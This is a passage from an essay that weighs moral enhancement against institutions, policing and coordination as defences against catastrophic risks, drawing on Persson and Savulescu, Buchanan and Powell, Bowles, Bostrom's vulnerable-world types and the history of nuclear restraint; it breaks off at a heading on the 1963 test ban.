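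Araujo's preferred remedy is a world state. He takes the idea from Hans Morgenthau, a theorist of international relations who concluded in the 1960s that nuclear weapons had made the nation state obsolete, because no state could protect its citizens from an all-out attack. Haiden (2022), in *Regulating Human Enhancement Technologies*, argues similarly that only a world state could regulate enhancement everywhere. Araujo concedes that a world state is no less utopian than it was fifty years ago, and suggests that moral enhancement might help to bring one about. Governments would need a great deal of trust to hand over their weapons, and the lack of trust was the original problem. Kant also feared that if one power absorbed all the others, the resulting government would become a despotism and then collapse into anarchy.

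### Can institutions make people better?

Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, agree that humanity urgently needs a better moral character, but they expect most of the improvement to come from institutions and living conditions. They accept that morality evolved in small, competing groups but deny that this makes it rigid, because an evolved trait can still depend on the environment in which it develops. Some species of water flea, for example, grow protective armour only if they detect chemical traces of predators. Buchanan and Powell think hostility to outsiders similarly develops when people grow up with signs that other groups are dangerous, such as infectious disease, scarcity, or stories about enemies.

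They therefore recommend making people's lives more secure through markets, property rights, the rule of law and democratic government. They would also reduce disease through sanitation and vaccination, and protect these gains from propaganda that makes other groups seem threatening. None of these measures directly alters anyone's moral capacities. They point out that states first reduced violence by monopolising the use of force, that markets then rewarded people for cooperating with strangers, and that a system of human rights came later. They cite Britain's abolition of the slave trade, and later of slavery in its empire, as one example of a moral change whose cost shows it was more than a declaration. The order of events fits their theory, but literacy and wealth rose over the same centuries, and the order alone cannot show which of these changes mattered most.

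Buchanan and Powell apply the same approach to climate change. They think much of the political opposition to climate policy in the United States comes from false beliefs about the evidence, and they find it implausible that a drug could correct them. International agreements can give countries incentives to cooperate, and cooperation can then foster less selfish attitudes. They also think institutions can make up for people's neglect of the future. For example, a company that may have to pay damages in ten years has a reason to think about what its product will do by then.

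Buchanan and Powell see population-wide moral change largely as a result of good institutions, and do not claim that humanity can manage without it. Kant likewise wrote that good morals in a people can be expected only under a good constitution. The institutions would therefore have to work at first on people who had not yet improved, which matters when a danger is urgent. Buchanan and Powell concede that the institutions they want may come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

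Persson and Savulescu (2019), in *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement*, reply that people can stop being hostile to outsiders without starting to care about them. A merchant who no longer fears foreigners may trade with them and still not care what happens to those who have nothing to sell. People who will live centuries from now can offer nothing in return, so cooperation cannot extend to them. They also think the water flea is a poor comparison, because a flea that has grown armour keeps it after the predators have gone, whereas human hostility can lie dormant in peaceful times and return when a threat appears.

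In their earlier reply to the same critics, Persson and Savulescu add that people favour relatives and friends even in rich, secure societies, because the best jobs and the highest status are always scarce. Buchanan and Powell answer that many organisations now have rules against nepotism and that some work quite well. If so, the rules presumably work without making managers care less about their relatives, which suggests that an institution can sometimes change how people act without changing how they feel.

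Concern for strangers may also be less necessary for preventing catastrophes than for being a good person. A merchant who sees foreigners only as customers still has a strong reason not to want a pandemic. His lack of concern matters most when the victims are people he will never need, such as subsistence farmers in a warming climate or people born after his death.

The philosopher Norbert Paulo and the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz make a more general objection. They accuse advocates of moral enhancement of *methodological individualism*, which here means explaining what societies do by what goes on in their members' minds. They argue that the advocates propose treating individual brains without first properly diagnosing the causes of problems such as climate change, and that solving those problems very likely requires collective action. The two governments in the example above illustrate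 part of the objection. They could arm or hold back with the same motives, depending on whether inspectors were available, so a psychologist who examined only their leaders would miss the cause.

Persson and Savulescu respond that no social structure persists independently of the minds of most of its citizens. That is true, but citizens can sustain a structure for reasons other than altruism. Drivers in a country keep to the same side of the road because each expects the others to, and perfectly selfish drivers would do it too. A ban on making dangerous pathogens could survive in much the same way, through habit, fear of prison and the expectation that other people will obey. Institutions do need some kind of public support, but this reply does not show that the support has to be moral.

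### Will selfish voters restrain themselves?

Persson and Savulescu have a better reply, about how institutions come into existence. Buchanan and Powell say that the threat of punishment affects people's behaviour much more strongly than oxytocin does. Persson and Savulescu don't deny this, but point out that punishment works by appealing to selfish motives. People in affluent countries would probably do more to help the global poor and limit climate change if the law punished them for failing to. But voters who care little about the people such a law would help are unlikely to support it.

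This reply is stronger when the people who benefit are not the voters. It is convincing about foreign aid, which voters pay for and other people receive. It is also fairly convincing about climate change, since, as Buchanan and Powell note, the damage falls disproportionately on poorer people, who tend to live in hotter places. But a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would kill the voters themselves, so they don't need to be altruistic to oppose it.

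Voting for a rule is also different from obeying one voluntarily. CORE Econ's four farmers were each tempted to let the others pay for the irrigation system, but all four would vote out of self-interest for a rule that made everyone pay. They would be like Kant's intelligent devils, who want laws for their own protection but would like to be exempt.

Suppose that each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of an engineered pandemic that kills a tenth of the population. Each voter then has a one-in-10,000 chance of dying from it each year. Screening DNA orders and improving ventilation would halve the danger and cost 100 dollars a head. Each voter would be paying 100 dollars to remove a one-in-20,000 chance of death, or 2 million dollars for each death prevented. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at more than 13 million dollars when it assesses safety rules. The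 pandemic figures are made up, but if the real ones were similar, a completely selfish voter who understood the programme would vote for it.

She might well not understand it. One vote almost never decides an election, so she has little selfish reason to study the figures. She might also be short-sighted. Persson and Savulescu observe that the bias towards the near future affects people's concern for themselves as well as for others. A voter who discounts future harms by 5 per cent a year gives a harm fifty years away less than a tenth of the weight of the same harm today. An elderly voter may expect to be dead by then, and people who are not yet born cannot vote at all. Self-interest is therefore a much more promising defence against a danger in the next decade than against one in the next century.

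Free-riding also occurs between countries. If a country with 1 per cent of the world's population ran the pandemic programme alone, it might remove only a hundredth as much of the danger. Its voters would then pay 200 million dollars for each death prevented among them, and selfish voters would refuse. They would support a treaty under which every country ran the programme, but would be tempted to let their own country cheat.

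Because countries can free-ride on one another, the failures that Persson and Savulescu cite could reflect weak enforcement rather than a lack of moral concern. They say that agreements that could solve climate change and global poverty have been under discussion at the United Nations for decades, and blame their failure on people's insufficient moral motivation. But governments might also reject such agreements if their voters cared a great deal about their own grandchildren but expected other countries to cheat.

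Persson and Savulescu provide a reason to expect more from voters. To explain why people with weak moral motivation would agree to strengthen it, they say that people can recognize in a calm moment that they ought to drive and fly less, predict that they will later give in to convenience, and take an enhancer in advance. But someone with that foresight could also vote for a fuel tax, which would restrain both her later self and everyone else. Persson and Savulescu might reply that a tax imposes an obvious cost, whereas taking an enhancer is easy. Yet the enhancer is supposed to make her accept the same sacrifices, so anyone who understood its effects would have much the same reason to avoid it.

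### When incentives backfire

So far, the case for institutions has assumed that rewards and punishments leave people's morals as they were. The economist Samuel Bowles disputes this in *The Moral Economy* (2016). The philosopher David Hume had advised people designing constitutions to assume that every man is a knave. Bowles argues that laws designed for knaves can make people behave more like knaves, because an incentive may weaken the moral motive lawmakers wanted it to reinforce.

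His best-known evidence comes from an experiment by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, published as *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks. When parents collected their children late, a teacher had to stay behind. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. From the fifth week, six of the centres fined parents 10 shekels, a little under three dollars, for each child they collected ten or more minutes late, while the other four introduced no fine. Over the following weeks, late arrivals rose to about twice their earlier rate at the six centres, with no similar rise at the other four. The six centres abolished the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, but parents kept coming late at the new rate.

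The usual explanation is that parents had felt bad about inconveniencing the teacher, and the fine made lateness seem like a service they could buy. The fine was low compared with a parking fine in Israel at the time, which was 75 shekels. A fine of several hundred shekels would probably have made nearly everyone punctual. The experiment also involved only ten centres, and picking up a child late is very different from hiding a weapons programme.

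Bowles gives another example, this one from a profession that public safety depends on. In 2001 the Boston fire department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of fifteen days a year, and cut the pay of firefighters who exceeded it. Ten times as many firefighters called in sick over Christmas and New Year as had the year before. This was not a controlled experiment, and some firefighters may simply have been angry about the new policy. But Bowles thinks incentives do damage partly by making people angry at being treated as cheats.

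A simple inequality shows when the damage matters. Suppose that breaking a rule would bring someone a gain *g*, that the chance of being caught is *q*, and that the penalty is *F*. Let *m* be the weight of the person's conscience, measured in the same units. The person obeys when

*m* + *qF* > *g*.

A penalty adds *qF* to the left-hand side but may reduce *m*. In Haifa the teachers noticed every late parent, so *q* was close to 1, but *F* was so small that for many parents *m* apparently fell by more than *qF*. When detection is likely and the penalty is severe, the loss of *m* hardly matters, which is why few people worry that laws against murder will weaken the reluctance to kill.

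Institutions depend more on conscience when offenders are unlikely to be caught. If the chance of catching an offender is one in a hundred, the penalty must be more than a hundred times the gain to deter someone with no conscience. Many rules about dangerous technology are hard to enforce for this reason. A researcher who spills a culture while alone in a laboratory at night can decide whether to report it. An engineer may be the only person outside a secret weapons programme's management who knows that the inspectors have missed a building. If a system treats such people as suspects, they may stay silent, and the loss of their reports could do more harm than the fear of punishment prevents.

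Incentives don't always displace morals. When Ireland introduced a small tax on plastic shopping bags in 2002, their use fell by more than 90 per cent within weeks. Bowles attributes this partly to the publicity campaign before the tax, which presented the tax as a way to protect the countryside. The Haifa parents were fined without any moral message. A laboratory that wanted its staff to report accidents could similarly explain whom the reporting rule protects, and punish concealment much more heavily than the accident.

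For institutions to work, only the people who could break an important rule without anyone noticing need a strong conscience. If only a few hundred laboratories can make a dangerous virus, these people are the laboratories' staff and inspectors, whom employers can select and train. But almost everyone would need a strong conscience if anybody could make the virus at home.

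## How many people have to behave well for each kind of danger?

How many people need a strong conscience depends on how a technology could cause a catastrophe. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom distinguishes four types of danger. A new technology might make mass destruction so easy that a few malicious people would do it (Type 1). It might give powerful actors, usually states, a strong reason to do something enormously destructive (Type 2a). It might tempt a great many people to do something slightly harmful that adds up to a disaster (Type 2b). Or it might carry a hidden danger that well-meaning people discover only by setting it off (Type 0). Bostrom thinks changing people's preferences could help a lot with some of these and hardly at all with others.

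### Easy mass destruction

This danger can arise even if making the weapon takes some skill and time. Bostrom imagines a world in which five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could use that year to make a pathogen that would kill billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be gone within a few years. He notes that al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

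Bostrom uses the term *apocalyptic residual* for the small fraction of people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. They might do it out of ideology, revenge or delusion, or to see what would happen. The threat of punishment does not deter them. They can cause a catastrophe only if they are empowered actors. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. He does not derive this rate from data, but it would mean over 8,000 people today.

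If one attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe, moral improvement would have to reduce the number of empowered people in the residual to zero. Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would lower the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. He does not show his calculation, but the following reconstruction gives the same range.

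Suppose the residual has *S* members and it would take *T* of them to devastate civilisation. Suppose also that *T* lies between 1 and *S*, with each tenfold range equally likely, so that it is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. Halving the residual then prevents the catastrophe only if *T* is between *S*/2 and *S*, an interval of length log₁₀(2), or about 0.30, on a logarithmic scale. If *S* is 1,000, the whole scale has a length of 3, so the chance that *T* falls in that interval is 0.30/3, or 10 per cent. If *S* is a million, the scale has a length of 6 and the chance is 5 per cent. Even removing nine-tenths of the residual would eliminate only a third of the risk in the first case and a sixth in the second.

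The result depends heavily on the assumption about *T*. If a catastrophe were known to require nearly everyone in the residual, halving the residual would prevent it. Bostrom's estimate also leaves out indirect effects, such as easier policing.

### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose that *N* people have the means to cause a catastrophe, and that each has the same chance *p* of using it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that they all refrain is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that at least one of them attacks is therefore

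1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

| Empowered actors (*N*) | *p* is one in a million | *p* is one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 100 million | almost 100% | 63% |

If 100 million actors have the technology, making each of them a hundred times less likely to attack still leaves a 63 per cent chance of an attack each year. Taking the technology away from 99 million of them instead would leave the same risk, because when each actor's yearly probability of attacking (*p*) is small, the overall risk depends almost entirely on the number of actors (*N*) multiplied by *p*.

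It seems feasible to reduce the danger much more by restricting access than by making people less violent. If a weapon needs a rare material or a very expensive machine, controlling that one item might reduce the number of people who can make the weapon from 100 million to 1,000. That is a 100,000-fold reduction, and no known school, religion or drug comes close to reducing violence by that much.

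Restricting access would help less if the most dangerous people were also the most determined to get it. If the 1,000 people who keep access include one infiltrator with a 10 per cent chance of attacking each year, the yearly risk is about 10 per cent rather than the 0.1 per cent in the table. Examining the character of those who keep access would therefore make sense. Bostrom suggests that closer screening of job applicants could meaningfully reduce the risk in the first few years after a dangerous discovery in biology, when only specialists in a certain type of laboratory could use it.

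Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation might last. For nuclear weapons he sets *N* at about 2, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For biotechnology he searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for work on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015, and found about 180,000 names on five or more papers. He uses this as a rough count of the people who could exploit some future technique for ending civilisation.

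In Sotos's model, the chance that civilisation has ended reaches one-half after about 0.7/(*Np*) years, where *N* is the number of people able to end it and *p* is each person's yearly chance of doing so, by blunder or malice. For that to take at least a century, *p* could be no more than about one in 290 with two leaders, or one in 26 million with 180,000 biologists. Each biologist would have to be about 90,000 times less likely than each leader to cause the disaster.

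The technique Sotos imagines does not yet exist, and publishing five papers on genetics does not show that someone could use it, so these figures should not be taken as a forecast. He also assumes that an attack always succeeds. Good defences would reduce *N*, because fewer people could overcome them.

The assumption that people decide independently is also doubtful, since a war or a popular ideology could lead many of them to attack at once. Attacks would then cluster, so for the same average number, more years would have none, but the bad years would be worse. This matters if civilisation could survive one attack but not ten.

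People also differ in how dangerous they are. Suppose that ten people in a population of a million each have a 10 per cent chance of attacking in a given year, and that nobody else would ever attack. The chance of at least one attack is 65 per cent, almost the same as if all million people each had a one-in-a-million chance. But with only ten dangerous people, moral improvement among the other 999,990 would not reduce the danger. Real populations are probably closer to this case, since hardly anybody wants to kill millions of strangers. The formula alone therefore does not show that everyone has to improve.

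Treating everyone might even make some attackers more dangerous. *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* argues that moral bioenhancement could increase the threat from certain kinds of malicious people while reducing it from others. For example, someone who thinks humanity deserves to die for how it treats animals might become more determined if a drug increased his sympathy for animals.

### Powerful actors with a reason to strike

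Ordinary fear is enough to make a state dangerous if striking first is safe and waiting is not. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes it easy to track the submarines nuclear powers could use to retaliate. Whichever side struck first would destroy the other and would survive fairly well, or might at least think it would survive. The security dilemma would push both governments to attack, not only to arm.

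Very few people can start a nuclear war. *Who shapes global risk* gives the example of a possible nuclear war between Pakistan and India, over which its author's neighbours have no influence. The group is somewhat larger than the heads of government because, as Bostrom notes, officers without the authority to launch nuclear weapons have sometimes had the physical ability to do so. But it is still tiny compared with the number of people who might one day be able to make a pathogen.

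A world with few decision-makers is still dangerous if each of them is fairly likely to attack. If two governments each had a 1 per cent chance of starting a war in any year, the chance of war over fifty years would be about 63 per cent. Halving each government's chance would reduce this to 39 per cent. These figures treat the two governments' decisions as independent, which is a simplification because hostile governments react to each other. Still, a moderate improvement in two governments reduces the risk far more than the same improvement in 100 million potential attackers.

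Bostrom therefore thinks that making even a few powerful states more peaceful could be very helpful. He says the possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other roughly as Finland and Sweden do. He considers this change difficult, but less difficult than changing almost every member of the apocalyptic residual.

### Many small contributions

When the danger comes from billions of people each doing a little damage, some can misbehave without causing a catastrophe. In Bostrom's example, almost everyone can take some action that saves them a share of their yearly income, but civilisation collapses if half the world's population takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent could be enough to tempt that many people, and mentions how little most people give to global charity.

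Suppose people become so much more altruistic that it takes a saving of 2 per cent of their income to tempt half of them. Bostrom calls this a dramatic increase, but it would prevent the catastrophe only if the action saved people between 1 and 2 per cent. If it saved them 3 per cent, more than half would still act. Bostrom admits that his comparison with charity may be too pessimistic, because people might sacrifice more to avoid contributing to a disaster than to do good.

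A tax could cover many more cases. If the action saved people 3 per cent of their income, a 4 per cent tax on anyone who took it would make it unprofitable, even for people who had become no kinder. Enforcement would not need to be perfect. Bostrom points out that greenhouse gases take a long time to reach dangerous levels, so governments can penalise polluters afterwards and let a few escape.

Somebody still has to introduce the tax, and moral change might be more useful at that stage. Bostrom acknowledges that if many people became slightly more benevolent, society might become cooperative enough to support stronger government action. Persson and Savulescu say something similar about voters.

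### Accidents and honest mistakes

A catastrophe might not require any bad motives. In 1954 American scientists expected a test bomb, Castle Bravo, to yield about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. Scientists had earlier calculated that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere, and if they had been wrong about that instead, everyone might have died.

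Bostrom classes a disaster as a hidden accident only if the people responsible would have gone ahead even with perfect coordination, because they thought the benefits outweighed the risks. If they knew about the risk but took it because they feared a rival would get there first, he counts it as a case of powerful actors responding to bad incentives. Kindness and treaties would therefore do little to prevent a true hidden accident. More caution might help, but only if no one less cautious then ran the same experiment.

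Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why a group is likely to include one incautious actor. The *unilateralist's curse* arises when several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgement of whether it would do good, so the most optimistic of them determines whether it happens. In one of their examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks it would do more good than harm and goes ahead.

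Suppose the step is harmful, and each of the 20 countries has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The formula is the same as for attackers, but *p* is now the chance of an honest error. Better motives would not help, because everyone in the example already cares only about the common good.

Auctions have a similar problem. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong 2016) explains that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since everybody else thought the item was worth less. Bostrom and his co-authors give a real case of one person's optimism harming others. In 1859, a landowner called Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but had not. Austin thought a few could do little harm, but their descendants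 destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position be less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence or agree to follow a majority vote. In the twenty-country example, the chance that a majority would wrongly judge the step safe is less than one in a billion. If the countries cannot communicate, each can demand stronger evidence before it acts. In one version of the model with four actors, each should go ahead only if the benefit seems at least as large as the typical error in such estimates.

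Voting works this well only if the countries make their mistakes independently. If all twenty used the same faulty climate model, they could all make the same mistake, much as the scientists at Castle Bravo shared one wrong assumption about lithium. Requiring unanimity is also risky. If each country had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good treaty, the treaty would fail 64 per cent of the time.

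Critics doubt that unilateral action usually does harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* stresses an admission by Bostrom and his co-authors that history does not clearly support their principle. Dissidents and inventors have often done good by defying their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the US position in Vietnam was, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies were perhaps too hostile to independent action, so the curse partly corrected another bias. But neither side's historical examples include an action that could have ended civilisation. A society can't learn from a mistake it doesn't survive, so there is good reason for individuals to defer more to others when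 the possible harm is that large.

Deference is arguably a moral trait, since it takes some humility to hold back when one feels sure. But only those able to act would need it, which in the sulphate example means the governments of twenty countries.

### Total effort, weakest links and best shots

Economists also study how many people must contribute to a *public good*, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped to provide it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguishes between public goods that depend on everyone's total effort, on the smallest contribution (the *weakest link*), or on the largest (the *best shot*).

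The economist Scott Barrett applies the distinction to countries in the opening chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Limiting climate change depends on total effort, so one country can make up for another's failure. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest link, because the disease can spread again from any country where it survives. A single country or a small group can build a particle collider and publish the results for everyone.

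Preventing easy mass destruction is a weakest-link problem. Bostrom says that if one release of a pathogen could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even a single state to lack adequate safeguards. Preventing a first strike is also a weakest-link problem, but only among the states able to strike. Preventing a hidden accident is partly a best-shot problem, because one careful physicist can find the flaw in an experiment and warn everybody else. It is also a weakest-link problem, because one laboratory that ignores the warning could still cause the accident.

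Hirshleifer argues that free-riding is a smaller problem when the outcome depends on the smallest contribution (the "weakest link") and a larger one when it depends on the largest (the "best shot"). In the weakest-link case, nobody can rely on others to make up for their own neglect. He thinks this explains why people often behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on each person doing their duty. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, report experiments that strongly support the theory.

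This is encouraging where states want to prevent a catastrophe, but it does not apply to the apocalyptic residual, who want to cause one. Even if every state is willing, one may fail if there are enough of them. If each of 190 states independently had a 99 per cent chance of maintaining its safeguards, the chance that all of them did would be only about 15 per cent. With five states it would be 95 per cent.

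Barrett gives another reason why small groups find it easier to cooperate. Two countries that pollute a shared lake can each threaten to start polluting again if the other does. In a larger group, members who punish a cheat by abandoning their own efforts lose more of the benefits of cooperation, so the threat is harder to believe. For example, when the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, other countries were still willing to carry it out.

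Best-shot goods need the fewest contributors, and sometimes one country will pay for them out of self-interest. Barrett says the United States stood to gain more from a polio vaccine than the vaccine cost, so it had enough reason to develop one alone. Vaccines for tropical diseases have fared worse because rich countries gain little from them. A pandemic that threatened rich countries would be more like polio, and one competent government acting in its own interest might pay for much of the research. In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett (2007) treats *mutual restraint*, agreement on what states ought not to do, as a separate problem. A good vaccine would make a pathogen less deadly, but governments would still have to agree not to use the pathogen as a weapon.

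### Watching everyone instead

Bostrom concludes that changing preferences could be a useful supplement, but would give only very partial protection unless somebody re-engineered human nature worldwide. He thinks a general solution would require two new capacities. *Preventive policing* would let a state stop almost any individual or small group from carrying out a seriously illegal act. *Global governance* would let the world make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. Policing is the main remedy for easy mass destruction, and global governance is the main remedy for first strikes and states that refuse to cut emissions. A deadly pathogen that anyone could make would require both, because each state would have to police its own population and some states might refuse.

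Bostrom illustrates extreme policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers check what it finds and can send the police. He calculates that covering the whole world at about 140 dollars per person per year would cost less than 1 per cent of global GDP.

False alarms would be a serious problem because plotters are so rare. Suppose 8,000 people out of 8 billion are plotting an attack, and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag about 8 million innocent people, a thousand for each plotter. Bostrom suggests that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. In this example, that would mean imprisoning 800,000 innocent people.

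He does not recommend building the system now, and says he has not settled whether it would be desirable overall. It could help despots suppress rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. But he warns that the system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. He therefore considers building it in advance and keeping it mostly switched off, though this would still risk what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

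Such a system would reduce the need for trustworthy citizens but create a need for trustworthy operators. Bostrom suggests designing it so that several independent bodies must all approve before it can operate. In principle, one honest body would then be enough to prevent misuse, which is much easier to achieve than honesty from every official, but a government that controlled the appointments to all of these bodies could get round the safeguard.

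Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the danger seriously but points out that nobody knows whether easy methods of mass destruction remain to be discovered. He describes an alternative, the Friendly World Hypothesis, according to which such technologies are extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even without drastic policing. He thinks the record of secret police such as the Stasi and the KGB should make people extremely hesitant to accept universal surveillance, and he suspects there are other solutions.

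Nielsen nevertheless asks whether somebody could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while protecting liberty at least as well as societies do today. He has not yet worked out how provably beneficial surveillance would operate, but he sees some hope because existing systems have had little outside oversight and so have obvious room for improvement. He also wants people to have self-interested as well as altruistic reasons to develop protective technology, for example through taxes on harmful products.

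In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković worries that surveillance could create more of the people it is supposed to catch. He proposes studying who joins the apocalyptic residual and why, since its membership is not fixed. Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. Ćirković suggests that totalitarian regimes and ideologies also radicalise a significant part of the real residual. If so, increasingly intrusive policing could radicalise more people, who would then seem to justify still more policing.

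A novel is weak evidence about real attackers. Aum Shinrikyo arose in democratic Japan, although the sect could still fit Ćirković's theory, which covers totalitarian ideologies as well as governments. The possible backlash also has to be weighed against the attacks that surveillance would stop. If surveillance stopped nine attempts in ten but doubled the number of attempts, successful attacks would still fall by 80 per cent, but they would not fall if it caused ten times as many attempts.

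Ćirković recommends both opposing totalitarianism and deradicalising people who might otherwise join the residual. He accepts that some would remain, but thinks this could gain time. He also proposes mapping possible technologies in advance so that researchers can avoid the dangerous ones. The map would need protection, since an attacker could use it to find those technologies. Deradicalisation is a form of moral change, but it concentrates on the people most likely to become dangerous rather than on the population as a whole.

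The table compares what moral change and coordination could do about each danger, with the unilateralist's curse in a row of its own.

| Danger | Decisive actors | What moral change could do | What coordination could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy mass destruction | Anyone with the means, possibly millions of people | Little, unless it affects nearly every potential attacker | Restrict access and screen those who keep it, though one uncooperative state could undo this |
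| Powerful actors with a reason to strike | A few governments and the officers able to launch their weapons | A lot, if the rival governments all become more peaceful | A lot, if agreements and inspections make it safe to wait |
| Many small contributions | Billions of people, or the governments that can tax and regulate them | Little through voluntary sacrifice, more through support for taxes and rules | A lot, if the largest contributors take part |
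| Hidden accident | The people who run the experiment | Little through kindness, more through caution | Some, if outsiders check the work using different methods |
| Honest mistake by one of several actors | Everyone able to take the step alone | Little, unless people become more willing to defer to others | A lot, if they decide together and do not all share the same error |

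## Who kept nuclear weapons from being used, leaders or the public?

Governments built about 125,000 nuclear warheads in the seven decades after 1945, and none has used one in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki. Because so few people can start a nuclear war, this record appears to support the view that elite coordination is enough. But millions of people also protested against the bomb over the same period, and the historian Lawrence Wittner credits them with much of the restraint.

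### Two strategies in 1946

In May 1946 Albert Einstein telegraphed several hundred prominent Americans to ask for $200,000. The money was for a national campaign to tell people that "a new type of thinking is essential" if humanity was to survive, according to the New York Times report in Det danske Fredsakademi's *Time Line May 25, 1946*. Einstein chaired the new Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, and Leo Szilard became a trustee. By November the committee was trying to raise $1 million to publicise six statements of fact about atomic energy, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946).

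In a 1947 letter to potential donors for the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, Einstein wrote that control was possible only through the "aroused understanding and insistence" of the world's peoples. He did not expect new thinking to be enough by itself. According to Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein’s Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*, he wanted a supranational organisation that would make it impossible for any country to wage war. The book in which he argued for this sold more than 100,000 copies, but by 1949 the committee was largely inactive and governments had created no such organisation.

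The official plan required far fewer people to cooperate. In January 1946 the US government set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, with a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. They published their proposal in March as the U.S. State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). Under the plan, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, an international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world, run the plants that could make material for bombs, and do all research on atomic explosives. Nations would keep the safer activities, including most research and some power reactors, under licence and inspection.

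The consultants thought inspection alone would fail. If every country could legally enrich uranium for power stations, an inspector who found an enrichment plant would still have to work out how its owners meant to use the uranium. Under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, a national enrichment plant would be illegal whatever its purpose, so finding one would be enough to prove a violation.

The hard part of the plan was the transition. According to Atomic Archive's section on it, once the plan was in full operation, no nation would legally own atomic weapons and the United States would have lost nearly all of its lead. That would take years, and the Americans would still have bombs until then. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, adding that no state should be able to veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union proposed that states first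 ban and destroy atomic weapons and agree on controls later. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk, which is an example of the security dilemma. A study for the U.S. Congress describes the debate as ending in an impasse, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The plan failed even though only two governments really had to agree, so having few parties did not make agreement easy. Einstein's campaign might have pressured the American government, but Stalin did not depend on voters and would not have let the committee campaign among his citizens.

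### Why have governments held back since?

Deterrence is the simplest explanation of why the United States and the Soviet Union never attacked each other with nuclear weapons, since each could expect devastating retaliation. It explains less well why they held back against opponents who had no nuclear weapons. The United States had a monopoly until 1949, and later fought in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq without using the bomb. The Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan in defeat without using it either. Such restraint came into question in autumn 2022, when, according to the Nautilus Institute's *How to Assess Nuclear Threats in the Twenty-First Century*, evidence suggested that Russian military leaders were preparing for a possible nuclear strike to stop Ukrainian advances.

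The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of this restraint to a "nuclear taboo", a shared belief that using the weapons would be wrong. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) she compares American decisions in 1945, in Korea, in Vietnam and in the 1991 Gulf War. She finds that officials became steadily less willing to regard the bomb as just another weapon, even when their opponent could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. T. V. Paul, another political scientist, calls the restraint a tradition rather than a taboo, and puts more weight on the damage a first strike would do to a country's reputation.

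These motives are hard to tell apart. Colin Powell, the most senior US military officer during the Gulf War, writes in his memoirs that he had his staff study a nuclear attack on Iraqi troops in the desert. They found that seriously damaging a single armoured division would take many small nuclear weapons. The result disturbed him, which supports Tannenwald, but it also gave him a purely military reason to stick to conventional bombs.

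Mass protest could be part of either explanation. Tannenwald gives anti-nuclear campaigners some of the credit for creating the taboo. A president who felt no revulsion at using nuclear weapons might still hold back because he expected voters and allies to feel it.

### The test ban of 1963

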